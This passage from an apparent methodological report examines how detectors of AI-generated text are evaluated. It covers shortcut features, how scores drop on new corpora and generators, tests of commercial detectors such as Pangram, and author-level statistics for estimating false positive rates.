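The source-only check is a logistic regression trained to predict whether a text is human or machine-written from the novel's name, the publisher or archive that supplied the file, and the genre. In a corpus with one rewrite per excerpt, the novel's name gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because each novel has as many machine texts as human ones. The archive may still predict the label perfectly. If it does, the detector may be using traces of the archive, and no test within the corpus can rule that out. The generator's name is left out because it predicts the label in every corpus.

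**Length only.** An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that length predicts the label, as it did for GPT-5.5 in the study of 81 writers described earlier. A value below 0.5, like the 0.44 in the Russian study, means that the relationship between length and label learned in training was reversed in the held-out groups. For example, longer texts might be mostly machine-written in the training genres and mostly human in the test genre. Length is still a problem then, because a detector that uses it will make more errors on new genres.

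For the format-only check, the researcher counts line breaks, double spaces, curly quotation marks, dashes and bold phrases per 1,000 characters, before and after cleaning. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used 27 surface features, including sentence length and punctuation, on ten sets of scientific texts. On the three sets of arXiv abstracts, making the formatting uniform lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts, from between 0.95 and 1.00 to about 0.75 or slightly less. On the other seven sets it fell by less than 0.03. A large fall shows that formatting revealed the label, and the remaining score must come from other features.

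The format test also matters when comparing neural detectors, because some do not receive the formatting. Neural networks process text as tokens, and the tokeniser of one popular model, DeBERTa, discards line breaks and extra spaces. On the uncleaned arXiv sets, DeBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.69 to 0.77, while RoBERTa, which keeps the line breaks, scored above 0.99. RoBERTa's higher score is misleading, because it gave every text the same label when Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested it on four sets without the formatting clue.

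Shuffling the labels at random should bring the AUROC down to about 0.5, and a higher value suggests leakage. The Russian study's 0.36 has a different cause. Kirichenko shuffled the labels of whole sources, because shuffling individual documents would have put documents from the same source under both labels and brought the leak back. But he had only four machine sources against 124 human ones, so each shuffle moved the labels in large blocks, and individual shuffles gave AUROCs from 0.001 to 0.998. He concluded that the control could not work with this design. With a corpus of rewrites, the researcher can avoid this problem by swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs of original and rewrite, which leaves every novel half human and half machine.

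After these tests, the researcher normalises punctuation in both halves with the cleaning script described earlier, adding a step that rejoins words broken across lines, and retrains the detector. If its score on held-out authors barely changes, the detector was not relying much on formatting. The researcher also needs to rerun the baselines, because cleaning can leave its own traces, like the stray retweet markers.

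Finally, the researcher lists the features that influence the detector most and asks why each is more common in one half of the corpus. Multiplying a feature's weight by its standard deviation across the training texts gives a better ranking than weight alone. In the twelve-novel study, "exited" had a weight of +4.1, but the word is so rare that its standard deviation was about 0.07, giving a product of 0.3. A word with a weight of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 has more than twice the influence. Names, old spellings, broken words and website phrases on the list are signs of a shortcut. Other features, such as synonyms for "said", may come from the rewriting prompt.

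For neural detectors, researchers can use SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributed to a score. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) applied it to a detector trained on DetectRL, a widely used benchmark. They had found that 94.7% of the benchmark's Claude texts opened with a phrase such as "Here is", and that 98.5% contained this or another simple pattern, such as a refusal to do the task. In the text they examined with SHAP, words from the opening phrase were among the ten most important tokens. After they removed these patterns from the training data, the detector's decision on the same text depended on a wider range of words.

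A last check is to change the suspicious feature and leave the words alone. Voznyuk and Grabovoy took machine-written arXiv abstracts and broke their lines the way human abstracts do. For a public detector trained on HC3, an early corpus of ChatGPT answers, this lowered the average machine score by 0.20 to 0.27 on a 0-to-1 scale, after subtracting the effect of a similar edit in the machine style. The detector had not been trained on these abstracts, so it must have learned elsewhere to associate such line breaks with human writing.

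### When a simple baseline finds a real difference

Machine writing may really differ from human writing in ways that are easy to count, so a strong baseline is not always evidence of a leak. For example, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that language models overuse em dashes because of the markdown in their training data. If so, the dashes would appear in a model's texts however a researcher had collected them, and removing them would throw away real evidence.

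*CrisisFake* shows how hard it can be to tell a shortcut from a real sign of machine writing. Em dashes appeared in 21.3% of its machine posts written with an emotional framing, but in only 0.3% of its other machine posts and 0.8% to 1.2% of its human posts. In a balanced mix of emotional machine posts and human posts, about 95% of the posts with an em dash would be machine-written. If the other machine posts replaced the emotional ones, most of the posts with an em dash would be human. A detector trained on the first mix would learn to treat em dashes as a sign of machine writing, which would mislead it on the second.

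Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) ran into the same problem with a larger set of features. In *SV-Detect*, they used regular expressions (text-search patterns) to count typographic marks, markdown, phrases such as "Moreover" and "In conclusion", and leftovers from prompts. A logistic regression on these counts had an AUROC of 76 to 82 out of 100 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of generated, polished and rewritten text, and 88 to 91 on DetectRL. Their full detector, which uses the internal activations of a language model, scored 9 to 24 points higher.

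Some of the most heavily weighted patterns were em dashes and formal connectives, which may be real features of the generators' writing. Others were leftovers from prompts, which a person passing off machine text would delete. The higher score on DetectRL may therefore be partly due to the openings that Dingfelder and Riess found there, though the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of text. Running the same regular expressions on the cleaned version of DetectRL would show how much of the score depended on those openings.

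Voznyuk and Grabovoy distinguish differences caused by text processing from differences in the writing itself. In two sets of abstracts they audited, formatting barely separated human from machine text (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), yet a classifier using words and word pairs separated them with an F1 of at least 0.99. The human and machine abstracts also differed in average word length, which reformatting would not change, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat this difference as a legitimate signal.

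They also found that the surface baseline's score did not predict how badly a detector would do on other corpora. The correlation across their ten sets was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few sets. A high baseline score is therefore a reason to investigate a corpus, but a low score does not show that a detector trained on it will work elsewhere.

A researcher can test whether a feature is a leak by asking if it would still separate human from machine text in a corpus made differently. Differences in line breaks disappear when both halves go through the same script. Differences in word length remain, but they may still depend on the prompt or the genre, so they need a test with new prompts and new human sources. Pudasaini and colleagues found that the features that best separated the texts in one dataset were also the most sensitive to changes of subject, formatting and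 length. A feature that differs between human and machine text in the same direction across several generators, prompts and publishers is more likely to be a real sign of machine writing.

Even a real sign of machine text may be a poor reason to accuse someone. Generators may use more em dashes than most novelists, but some novelists use them constantly, and a detector that relies on dashes will flag those writers. Anyone passing off machine text can also remove the dashes in seconds. In the Russian study, replacing every em dash did not reverse any of the 464 verdicts, so its classifier did not depend on them. A publisher can run the same test on any feature near the top of its own list.

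## How far scores fall on other corpora, authors and generators

Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that an audit of one corpus does not predict how well a detector will do on others, so researchers also train detectors on one corpus and test them on another. Pudasaini and colleagues did this with two corpora from 2025 detection contests. The human-written half of the PAN corpus is largely fiction, including books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright texts. It also includes writing by people trying to disguise their style. The human-written half of the COLING corpus comes from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and the how-to site WikiHow.

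One study reduced each text to 30 measurements, such as the variation in sentence length and the share of pronouns, and trained four standard classifiers on each corpus. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had an F1 of 96.9 out of 100 on PAN when trained on that corpus, but the same trained model had an F1 of 67.2 on COLING. The classifiers trained on COLING had F1 scores between 78 and 83 on PAN, about the same as their scores on COLING or better.

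This seems to show that a detector trained mostly on fiction fails on web text, while one trained on varied web text works on both. The paper's other figures give reasons to doubt both conclusions.

### Scores that flagging every text would match

About 64% of the PAN test texts and 63% of the COLING ones are machine-written. A program that flagged every text would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the machine-written share, so its F1 would be about 78 on PAN and 77 on COLING. Three of the four classifiers trained on COLING scored within two points of 78 on PAN. Only logistic regression did clearly better than flagging everything, with a score of 82.8.

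The best of the four on COLING, a random forest, had an F1 of about 80, but that score barely reflects how often it flagged human writing. In a set of 10,000 test texts, it caught 6,141 of the 6,280 machine texts but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, a false positive rate of 74%.

### A harder corpus or a failure to transfer

A detector may also score worse on a second corpus because that corpus is harder for any detector. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary model that scores 90 on corpus A, its training corpus, and 75 on corpus B. The 15-point loss is the source drop. If a model trained on B scores 80 there, the model trained on A is only 5 points worse, and that difference is the target drop. The other 10 points come from B being harder than A.

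The control is therefore to train the same kind of detector on the second corpus and test it on the same texts. Calderon and colleagues ran more than 14,000 tests of this kind on seven language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, and found that large falls in score from the first corpus to the second often occurred because the second was harder. AI-text detection was not among the seven tasks, but Pudasaini and colleagues trained on both corpora, so the same comparison can be made with their results.

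| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 29.7 | 11.3 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 21.0 | 5.4 |
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 20.8 | 0.2 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 19.0 | −1.0 |

Of the 29.7 points that XGBoost lost, about 18 reflect the difficulty of COLING and 11 reflect what it had learned from PAN. The support vector machine, which in its simplest form is a linear classifier similar to logistic regression, scored about 77 whether it was trained on PAN or on COLING. Flagging every text would give the same score, so the small difference between the two versions doesn't show that the detector transferred well, and neither version may have learned anything useful about COLING.

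The target drop can also overstate how badly a detector from elsewhere does on the second corpus. A detector trained on the second corpus can exploit shortcuts in it, which raises the score used for comparison and makes the corpus look easier than it is.

### Different features in each corpus

Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to see which measurements mattered most to each model. The diversity of parts of speech mattered most in the PAN model. In the COLING model, the number of paragraphs mattered most, followed by how much a compression program could shrink the text. They take this lack of overlap as evidence that the classifiers had learned patterns specific to their own corpora, not a general property of machine writing.

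Human texts that the COLING model correctly let through had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the texts it flagged had a median of one, whether a person or a machine had written them. A 100-word excerpt from a novel often has only one or two paragraphs, so a rule that treats few paragraphs as a sign of machine writing would count against many human-written excerpts.

The evidence from parts of speech is less clear because the researchers seem to have calculated the part-of-speech measurement differently for each corpus. They define it as the entropy of a text's mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes, and it averages about 2.3 in PAN texts and 12.0 in COLING texts. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 2^12 = 4,096 word classes, but programs that label English words use no more than about 50. The COLING figure looks more like a count of the classes that occur in a text. If the PAN-trained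 classifiers received their most important input on a different scale, that mismatch caused part of the drop in their scores on COLING. The Russian study had a similar problem, in which a change in text cleaning reversed a detector's verdicts.

### The same threshold on different human texts

In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, Mady, Reschke and Schuller (2026) trained detectors on HC3 PLUS, which extends the HC3 corpus of ChatGPT answers with paraphrases, summaries and translations. They chose each detector's threshold on validation texts from that corpus and kept it fixed for every later test, as a publisher would have to.

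Two standard neural networks, BERT and RoBERTa, had balanced accuracies of 98.3% and 99.5% on new question-and-answer texts from HC3 PLUS. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of human texts left unflagged. On the English part of M4, a corpus with five human sources and eight generators, they averaged 79.6% and 77.9%, but made very different errors.

| Human source in M4 | Human texts flagged by BERT | Human texts flagged by RoBERTa |
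|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| WikiHow | 6.6% | 49.2% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 46.1% |
| arXiv | 41.5% | 0% |
| PeerRead (peer reviews) | 0% | 0.7% |
| Average | 11.8% | 29.5% |

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same texts, but RoBERTa flagged about half of the human texts from three sources as AI-written and none from arXiv, where BERT did worst. A researcher would choose RoBERTa after testing only on scientific abstracts but BERT after testing only on Reddit, and neither result is a safe guide for fiction.

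The best detector that Mady and colleagues built combined a newer network with 30 measurements of style, and its balanced accuracy on M4 was 86%. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the human answers in HC3 PLUS, 18.6% of the human texts in M4, and 44.5% of those in AI-Text-Detection-Pile, a collection of about 1.4 million texts from many sources. Its AUROC on M4 was still 0.944.

No detector was trained on M4, so we cannot say how much of the loss is due to harder texts. Training one as a control would help us explain the loss and decide what to change, but it would not lower the error rate for the people whose work the detector flagged.

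### New subjects and text types

The large experiment by Xia and colleagues, described in the section on prompts, does include the control. They trained separate detectors on scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, then tested each detector on all four. For this comparison they changed only the type of text and kept the generator and prompt the same.

Detectors were nearly perfect when the training and test texts were of the same type. The accuracy of detectors trained on abstracts, however, fell to as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on news classified it almost perfectly, so the drop of more than 40 points came from a failure to transfer rather than from news being hard to classify. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news, so the size of the drop also depends on the type of text used for training.

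To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers measured how far human and machine texts differed on each of 80 linguistic features, and how much that difference changed between the training and test texts. They then checked which changes went with lower accuracy. For example, if people used the passive voice more than the generator did in abstracts but less in news, a detector that had learned from abstracts to treat the passive as a sign of human writing would make mistakes on news.

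Changes in the use of the passive had the strongest correlation with accuracy across types of text, but it was only about 0.3, or roughly 9% of the variation. With 80 features, about four would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and no single feature remained significant once the researchers corrected for this. When only the generator changed, several features remained significant after the correction, including past tense verbs and the pronoun "it". A change of subject probably alters many features at once, which would explain why no single one has a strong correlation on its own.

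*Detecting the Machine* (2026) compares the effects of changing the generator and changing the corpus. It tested detectors trained on HC3 with text from five language models that were not in their training data. When the subject matter also came from HC3, changing the generator made little difference to RoBERTa, which had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five. On ELI5, a collection of answers to questions on a Reddit forum, the AUROC of another detector, DeBERTa, fell to between 0.50 and 0.61, whichever model had written the machine half.

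The same change can also have different effects on networks trained on the same data. DistilBERT, a smaller network trained on HC3, had an AUROC of 0.985 on ELI5 answers from one Llama model and 0.845 on answers from a small Qwen model. A researcher who tests only one network therefore cannot assume that the result holds for others.

### New generators

Performance can fall much further on a new generator than those AUROCs suggest. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, measured recall, the share of machine texts a detector catches, when the detector may flag only 1% of human texts. David used scientific abstracts, news and stories from a Reddit writing forum, and had four OpenAI models write counterparts to them. He trained a separate RoBERTa detector on each model's texts and tested each detector on all four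 models. The table gives average recall over ten training runs.

| Detector trained on | Recall on GPT-3.5 | Recall on GPT-4o | Recall on GPT-4.1 | Recall on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

The detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught 97% of GPT-3.5 texts but only 22% of texts by o4-mini, a model released about two years later. A detector trained on o4-mini caught 98% of that model's texts, so the first detector's low score was a failure to transfer to a generator it had not seen.

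Detectors trained on newer models did better on older models' texts than detectors trained on older models did on newer ones. The detector trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5 texts. The pattern was similar but milder across four generations of Anthropic's Claude. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 85% of that model's texts and 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. A publisher that can train on only one generator should therefore choose a recent one.

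David also tested Binoculars, the zero-shot detector described earlier. It needs no training texts, but it still did worse on newer generators. At the same 1% false positive rate, its recall on creative writing was 99% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-4.1 and 30% for o4-mini. On scientific abstracts, it caught 62% of the GPT-3.5 texts and none from the three newer models.

The detector's AUROC did not reflect most of this drop. On news by GPT-4o, the AUROC was 97% and the recall 1%. To see how this can happen, suppose 3% of human texts score above every machine text and the other 97% score below every machine text. A random machine text then outscores a random human text 97% of the time, so the AUROC is 97%. But a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts must be higher than every machine text's score, so the recall is zero.

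*Detecting the Machine* and the Waterloo thesis seem to disagree about how far scores fall on a new generator, partly because an AUROC of 0.98 can go with high or low recall at a strict threshold. The new generators also differed, since at least some of those in *Detecting the Machine* were small open models. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* reports recall at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% alongside AUROC, because detectors in real use have fixed thresholds and false accusations are harmful.

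At very strict thresholds, a detector's results can depend heavily on the random starting point of its training. David trained another detector on text from all eight OpenAI and Anthropic models and allowed it to flag only 0.1% of human texts. In three training runs that differed only in their starting point, it caught 8%, 16% and 90% of the GPT-4o texts, so a single run could make the same method look useless or excellent.

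Pudasaini and colleagues tested their two best classifiers on generators released after both corpora were complete. The test set had 761 texts by GPT-5.2, 1,049 by DeepSeek V3.2 and 228 by Gemini 3 Pro.

| Generator | Missed after training on PAN | Missed after training on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Neither classifier was reliably better, and each often missed texts from at least one generator. The COLING-trained classifier is the random forest that flagged 74% of human texts as AI-written in the earlier test, so its low miss rates on two generators are weak evidence that it can tell AI text from human text. This test contained no human texts, so it could not measure false positives.

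The share of text a detector catches can vary as much between versions of one company's model as between models from different companies. At the same threshold, the best detector by Mady and colleagues caught 99.6% of 23,463 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 82.7% of 1,000 answers by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### Unseen authors in the same setting

Scores fall much less in some tests, and one of the clearest examples involves new authors. The study by Maier and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its automatic checks, used texts from an experiment in which 81 people each wrote two short pieces without help, such as a condolence letter, a speech or wedding vows. The machine texts came in four versions: drafts by o4-mini, the same drafts edited by the participants, and imitations of the participants by Claude Opus 4.7 and by GPT-5.5. Both imitating models saw one sample of each participant's writing first.

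The detector used a fixed model that turns a text into 512 numbers. The model had been trained on Reddit posts to give similar numbers to texts by the same person, so a random split would have made it especially easy for the detector to recognise authors who appeared in both the training and test sets. Maier and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these numbers, using five-fold cross-validation grouped by author so that every test author was new.

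| Machine half | AUROC on unseen authors | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts by o4-mini | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| The same drafts after human editing | 0.971 | 0.565 |
| Imitations by Opus 4.7 | 0.952 | 0.517 |
| Imitations by GPT-5.5 | 0.931 | 0.880 |

The Opus result is the most convincing, because length was almost useless there and the detector still ranked 95 of every 100 pairs correctly. The detector had therefore learned something about Opus's writing that held across people. A classifier trained on the Opus imitations had an AUROC of 0.913 on the GPT-5.5 imitations, compared with 0.931 for one trained on GPT-5.5 itself. A classifier trained on the GPT-5.5 imitations had an AUROC of 0.888 on the Opus ones, compared with 0.952 for one trained on Opus itself. By the control described above, changing the generator lowered AUROC by about 2 points in the first case and 6 in the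 second.

However, little changed except the authors, since all 81 people wrote for the same experiment, on the same kinds of occasion and at about the same length. As in the test on *Whose Body?*, new authors alone lowered scores only a little. Scores fell far more in the cross-corpus studies, where the authors, subjects and sources all changed together.

### Commercial detectors on old novels

The best results on fiction come from commercial detectors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them and an open RoBERTa detector trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Of the 1,992 human passages in their corpus, 1,000 are excerpts from novels on Project Gutenberg published before 2000, and the rest are news articles, blogs, reviews and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage,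 following its content and structure without copying its wording.

| Detector | Human novel excerpts flagged | Machine novel excerpts missed, by generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% for all four |
| Originality.ai | 0.25% | 0% to 0.6% |
| GPTZero | 0.45% | 0% to 3.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 53% | 3.2% to 22.3% |

The open detector's failure fits the pattern of the generator studies, since it was trained on text from a far older model. Pangram's perfect score on 1,000 human excerpts and 4,000 machine ones is much better than any score in the cross-corpus tests. Length probably helped all the detectors, since the human novel excerpts average 967 words, compared with about 100 in the Christie study.

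The table also overstates the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose a threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts on which they measured the errors. They did this to give every product its best chance. Pangram's threshold was 1.0 for novels and 0.002 for restaurant reviews, and a publisher would not know in advance which to use.

They also report errors at fixed thresholds, with all the genres combined. At 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine texts, depending on the generator. Its results therefore hardly depended on tuning the threshold, but Originality.ai's did. With a threshold of 0.003 for novels, Originality.ai missed 0.2% of the Opus 4 excerpts, but at 0.5 it missed 37% of the Opus 4 texts across all genres. Its AUROC on those novels was nearly 1, which means it ranked the excerpts almost perfectly,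 so the difficulty was choosing the threshold.

The novels may also have been unusually easy to recognise as human. Jabarian and Imas note that some of the old texts have no full stops, so their software treated a whole excerpt as one sentence. This raised the average reading grade of the human novels to 44.8, compared with 8 to 10 for the machine versions. No current model writes a thousand words without a full stop unless asked to, so a detector can easily avoid a false positive on such an excerpt. Rerunning the test on only the excerpts with normal punctuation would show whether this affected the results.

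### What outsiders cannot know about a closed detector

McGlinchey and Barclay knew that *Whose Body?* was unseen because they had built the training set themselves. Outsiders testing Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai cannot tell whether the detector was trained on a given published novel. Jabarian and Imas point out that each company trains on private data and does not disclose the threshold it has optimised.

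Pangram's false positive rate of zero on the PAN novels may be a poor guide to how it would perform on a living novelist's work, because those novels may have been in its training data. Project Gutenberg's books are free, numerous and almost certainly written by humans, so a company building a detector would have the same reasons to use them as the researchers who assembled PAN. If Pangram did not train on the test novels, its result is excellent evidence that it works on books it has not seen, but the published figures don't show whether it trained on them.

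A researcher can avoid the problem by testing on books published after the detector's release, but must then make sure that people wrote them. *StoryScope* reports that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated, and that the share had risen by 41% in a year. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector estimated that about 78% of it was AI-generated. Detectors may have misjudged some of these books, but a researcher still can't safely label every new novel as human-written.

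AI-written novels mislabeled as human can greatly inflate a detector's measured false positive rate. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 recent novels and labels them all human, although language models wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human novels, so its true false positive rate is 1%. The researcher counts 99 flagged novels and reports 9.9%. Discarding every novel the detector flags does not help, because the measured rate then falls to zero no matter how many human novels it wrongly flagged. Using a different company's detector to clean the sample helps only if the two make different mistakes.

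Test material is better if its authorship can be shown without a detector. Writers can supply dated drafts of a new book, or a publisher can use unpublished manuscripts from before 2022, which an earlier section recommended as protection against memorisation. Those manuscripts are also unlikely to be in a detector company's training data. The publisher can run the detector on both the manuscripts and published novels of similar age, genre and length. A much higher false positive rate on the manuscripts would suggest that the detector, or the language model behind it, had already seen the published novels.

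Such a test set can lose its value once someone uses it, because submitting a manuscript to an online detector gives the company a copy. Unless the company's terms forbid training on customers' texts, a later version of the detector may have been trained on that manuscript. The publisher should check those terms first, record the date and the detector's version with the results, and keep some manuscripts back for testing the next version.

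## Counting authors when reporting error rates

When a publisher tests a detector on unseen manuscripts, the precision of the estimated error rate depends mostly on how many authors are in the test. Suppose the publisher runs 5,000 excerpts by two novelists through a detector, which wrongly flags 1% of one writer's excerpts and 5% of the other's. The average of 3% is accurate for these two but a poor guide to novelists in general, because a third writer's rate could be 0% or 30%.

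An error rate averaged over only two authors is a poor estimate. If the average is 3% and its standard error is 2 points, the textbook 95% interval is 3% plus or minus 25 points, or from zero to 28%, because the multiplier for two values is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. Another 5,000 excerpts by the same two novelists would not narrow it. The twelve-novel corpus of Suvanto and colleagues has this weakness, since Christie and Sayers wrote all 8,068 of its human excerpts.

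### The design effect

Statisticians who survey patients by clinic or students by class have the same problem, and they measure it with the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of excerpts per author is m, and ρ (rho) is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike a detector's verdicts are on excerpts by the same author. It is 0 if an error on one excerpt doesn't change the chance of an error on the author's other excerpts, and 1 if the detector gets all of an author's excerpts wrong or none of them. For example, if a detector flags 2% of human excerpts overall and ρ is 0.5, then after it flags one of an author's excerpts, it has a 51% chance of flagging the next.

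The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each verdict has variance σ², the sum of m verdicts for one author has variance mσ², plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different excerpts. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average, (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The first factor is the variance if the verdicts were independent, and the second is the design effect.

Dividing the number of excerpts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent excerpts that would estimate the error rate with the same precision.

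| Test set | Excerpts | Effective size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 authors, 50 excerpts each | 1,000 | 169 | 39 |
| 20 authors, 500 excerpts each | 10,000 | 196 | 40 |
| 200 authors, 50 excerpts each | 10,000 | 1,695 | 392 |

Testing ten times as many authors makes the test ten times as informative, but taking ten times as many excerpts from the same 20 authors adds almost nothing. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of authors divided by ρ, however many excerpts the researcher takes. For 20 authors, that limit is 200 if ρ is 0.1 and 40 if ρ is 0.5. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if everyone in a group is identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

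Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for detectors and novelists. Most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, although the range is very wide. Tests of language models sometimes give higher values. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

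Squaring the ratio of those two figures gives the design effect, about 9.3. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* gives ρ as the design effect minus one, divided by the average group size minus one. With about 16 questions per passage, ρ is roughly 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so 0.5 is high but not implausible.

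### The Epoch AI test

In July 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a test of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai that included an unusually large number of authors. The human-written half of the test consists of 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 well-known writers. A third of the writers are bloggers, a third fiction writers and a third scientists. A coding agent took the passages from archived copies that predate 2022 and checked each one against its source.

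Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the machine texts. Each model read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject of its own choice. Epoch AI summarized the subject of each piece in a short instruction, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, and gave that instruction to the same model without the passages. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain texts on matching subjects, so subject is unlikely to explain a difference in detection between them.

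The researchers removed titles and headings, which a detector could use as a shortcut. GPT-5.5 wrote about one and a half times the requested length, so they cut its long passages at the end of a sentence. After that, only the GPT-5.5 texts stopped in mid-thought, so the researchers removed the last sentences of other passages to hide the difference.

Epoch AI used each detector's own verdict at its default setting, as a customer would. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed" for a text they classify as part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted this as a miss on machine texts and would have counted it as a false positive on human ones, but neither detector returned it for any human passage.

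| Detector | Human fiction flagged (of 165) | Plain machine fiction missed (of 99) | Imitated fiction missed (of 99) | Imitated science missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 16 | 1 | 5 | 29 |

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, two were blog posts and one was scientific. Its false positive rate was 3.8% overall but 9.7% on fiction, so a fiction publisher that relied on the overall rate would get more than twice as many false accusations as it expected.

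All three detectors caught nearly all the plain machine texts. When the machine texts imitated an author's style, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific papers but only 1% to 5% of the stories. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports an average miss rate of 13% across all detectors and genres, which overstates the rate for fiction and understates it for scientific papers.

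Epoch AI tried only one method of imitation, so a publisher can't conclude from its results that imitated fiction is easy to catch. Another method is to train a model further on a novelist's books, and *StoryScope* cites work in which such training cut the detection rate on creative writing from 97% to 3%.

### An upper bound when there are no errors

A detector with no false positives in 165 fiction passages may still have a false positive rate above zero. If its rate were p and the passages were independent, the chance of seeing no false positives would be (1 − p)^165. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.8%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1.8%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of independent passages.

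Each author supplied five passages, some from the same work, so the passages are not independent, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The bound therefore depends on ρ.

| Assumption | Design effect | Effective number of passages | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages are independent (ρ = 0) | 1 | 165 | 1.8% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 | 55 | 5.5% |
| Only authors count (ρ = 1) | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 | 33 | 9% |

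The shortcut slightly overstates the last two bounds, which are 5.3% and 8.7% by the exact formula. We can't use the test to choose between the rows, because ρ describes how errors cluster and there were no errors. A cautious publisher should use 9% as the upper limit. The true share of novelists that Pangram or GPTZero wrongly flags could well be close to zero, but 33 authors are too few to show it.

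The bound also applies only to authors like those in the sample. Epoch AI chose well-known writers with a lot of freely available work, and a detector company may have trained its detector on some of it.

*Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by the organiser of a romance-reading community, describes a test of Pangram on 45 old books that had never appeared in digital form. The blogger scanned the books and ran the text through Pangram, which divided it into 8,029 segments averaging 359 words. Pangram labelled one segment as AI and three as AI-assisted. All four labels were due to the text-recognition software, an AI model that had invented tables on blank pages.

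Pangram made no false positives on 8,029 segments. If the segments were independent, the upper bound on its false positive rate would be 0.04%. If each book counts as one observation, the bound is 3/45, or 6.7%, and it is higher if some of the books share an author. The test is good evidence that Pangram does not depend on having memorised old books, because a detector that did would have flagged many of these. But it cannot show that Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than one novelist in a hundred.

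Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution set a limit on the false accusations it will tolerate and then compare detectors at that limit. The institution also has to decide whether the limit applies to passages or to authors. By the rule of three, a detector must be tested on 300 authors without an error to show that it misjudges fewer than 1% of authors.

### Resampling authors

When a test does contain errors, a researcher can estimate the uncertainty without knowing ρ by using a bootstrap that resamples authors. The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, draws new samples from it, and measures how much the result varies. For the 165 human fiction passages, it works as follows.

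1. List the 33 authors, with the detector's five verdicts for each.
2. Draw 33 names from the list at random, putting each name back after drawing it. Some authors will come up two or three times, and about a third will not come up at all.
3. Take all five verdicts for each name drawn, and take them twice if the name came up twice.
4. Calculate the false positive rate on these 165 verdicts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten thousand times.
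6. Sort the ten thousand rates. The 95% interval runs from the 250th lowest to the 250th highest.

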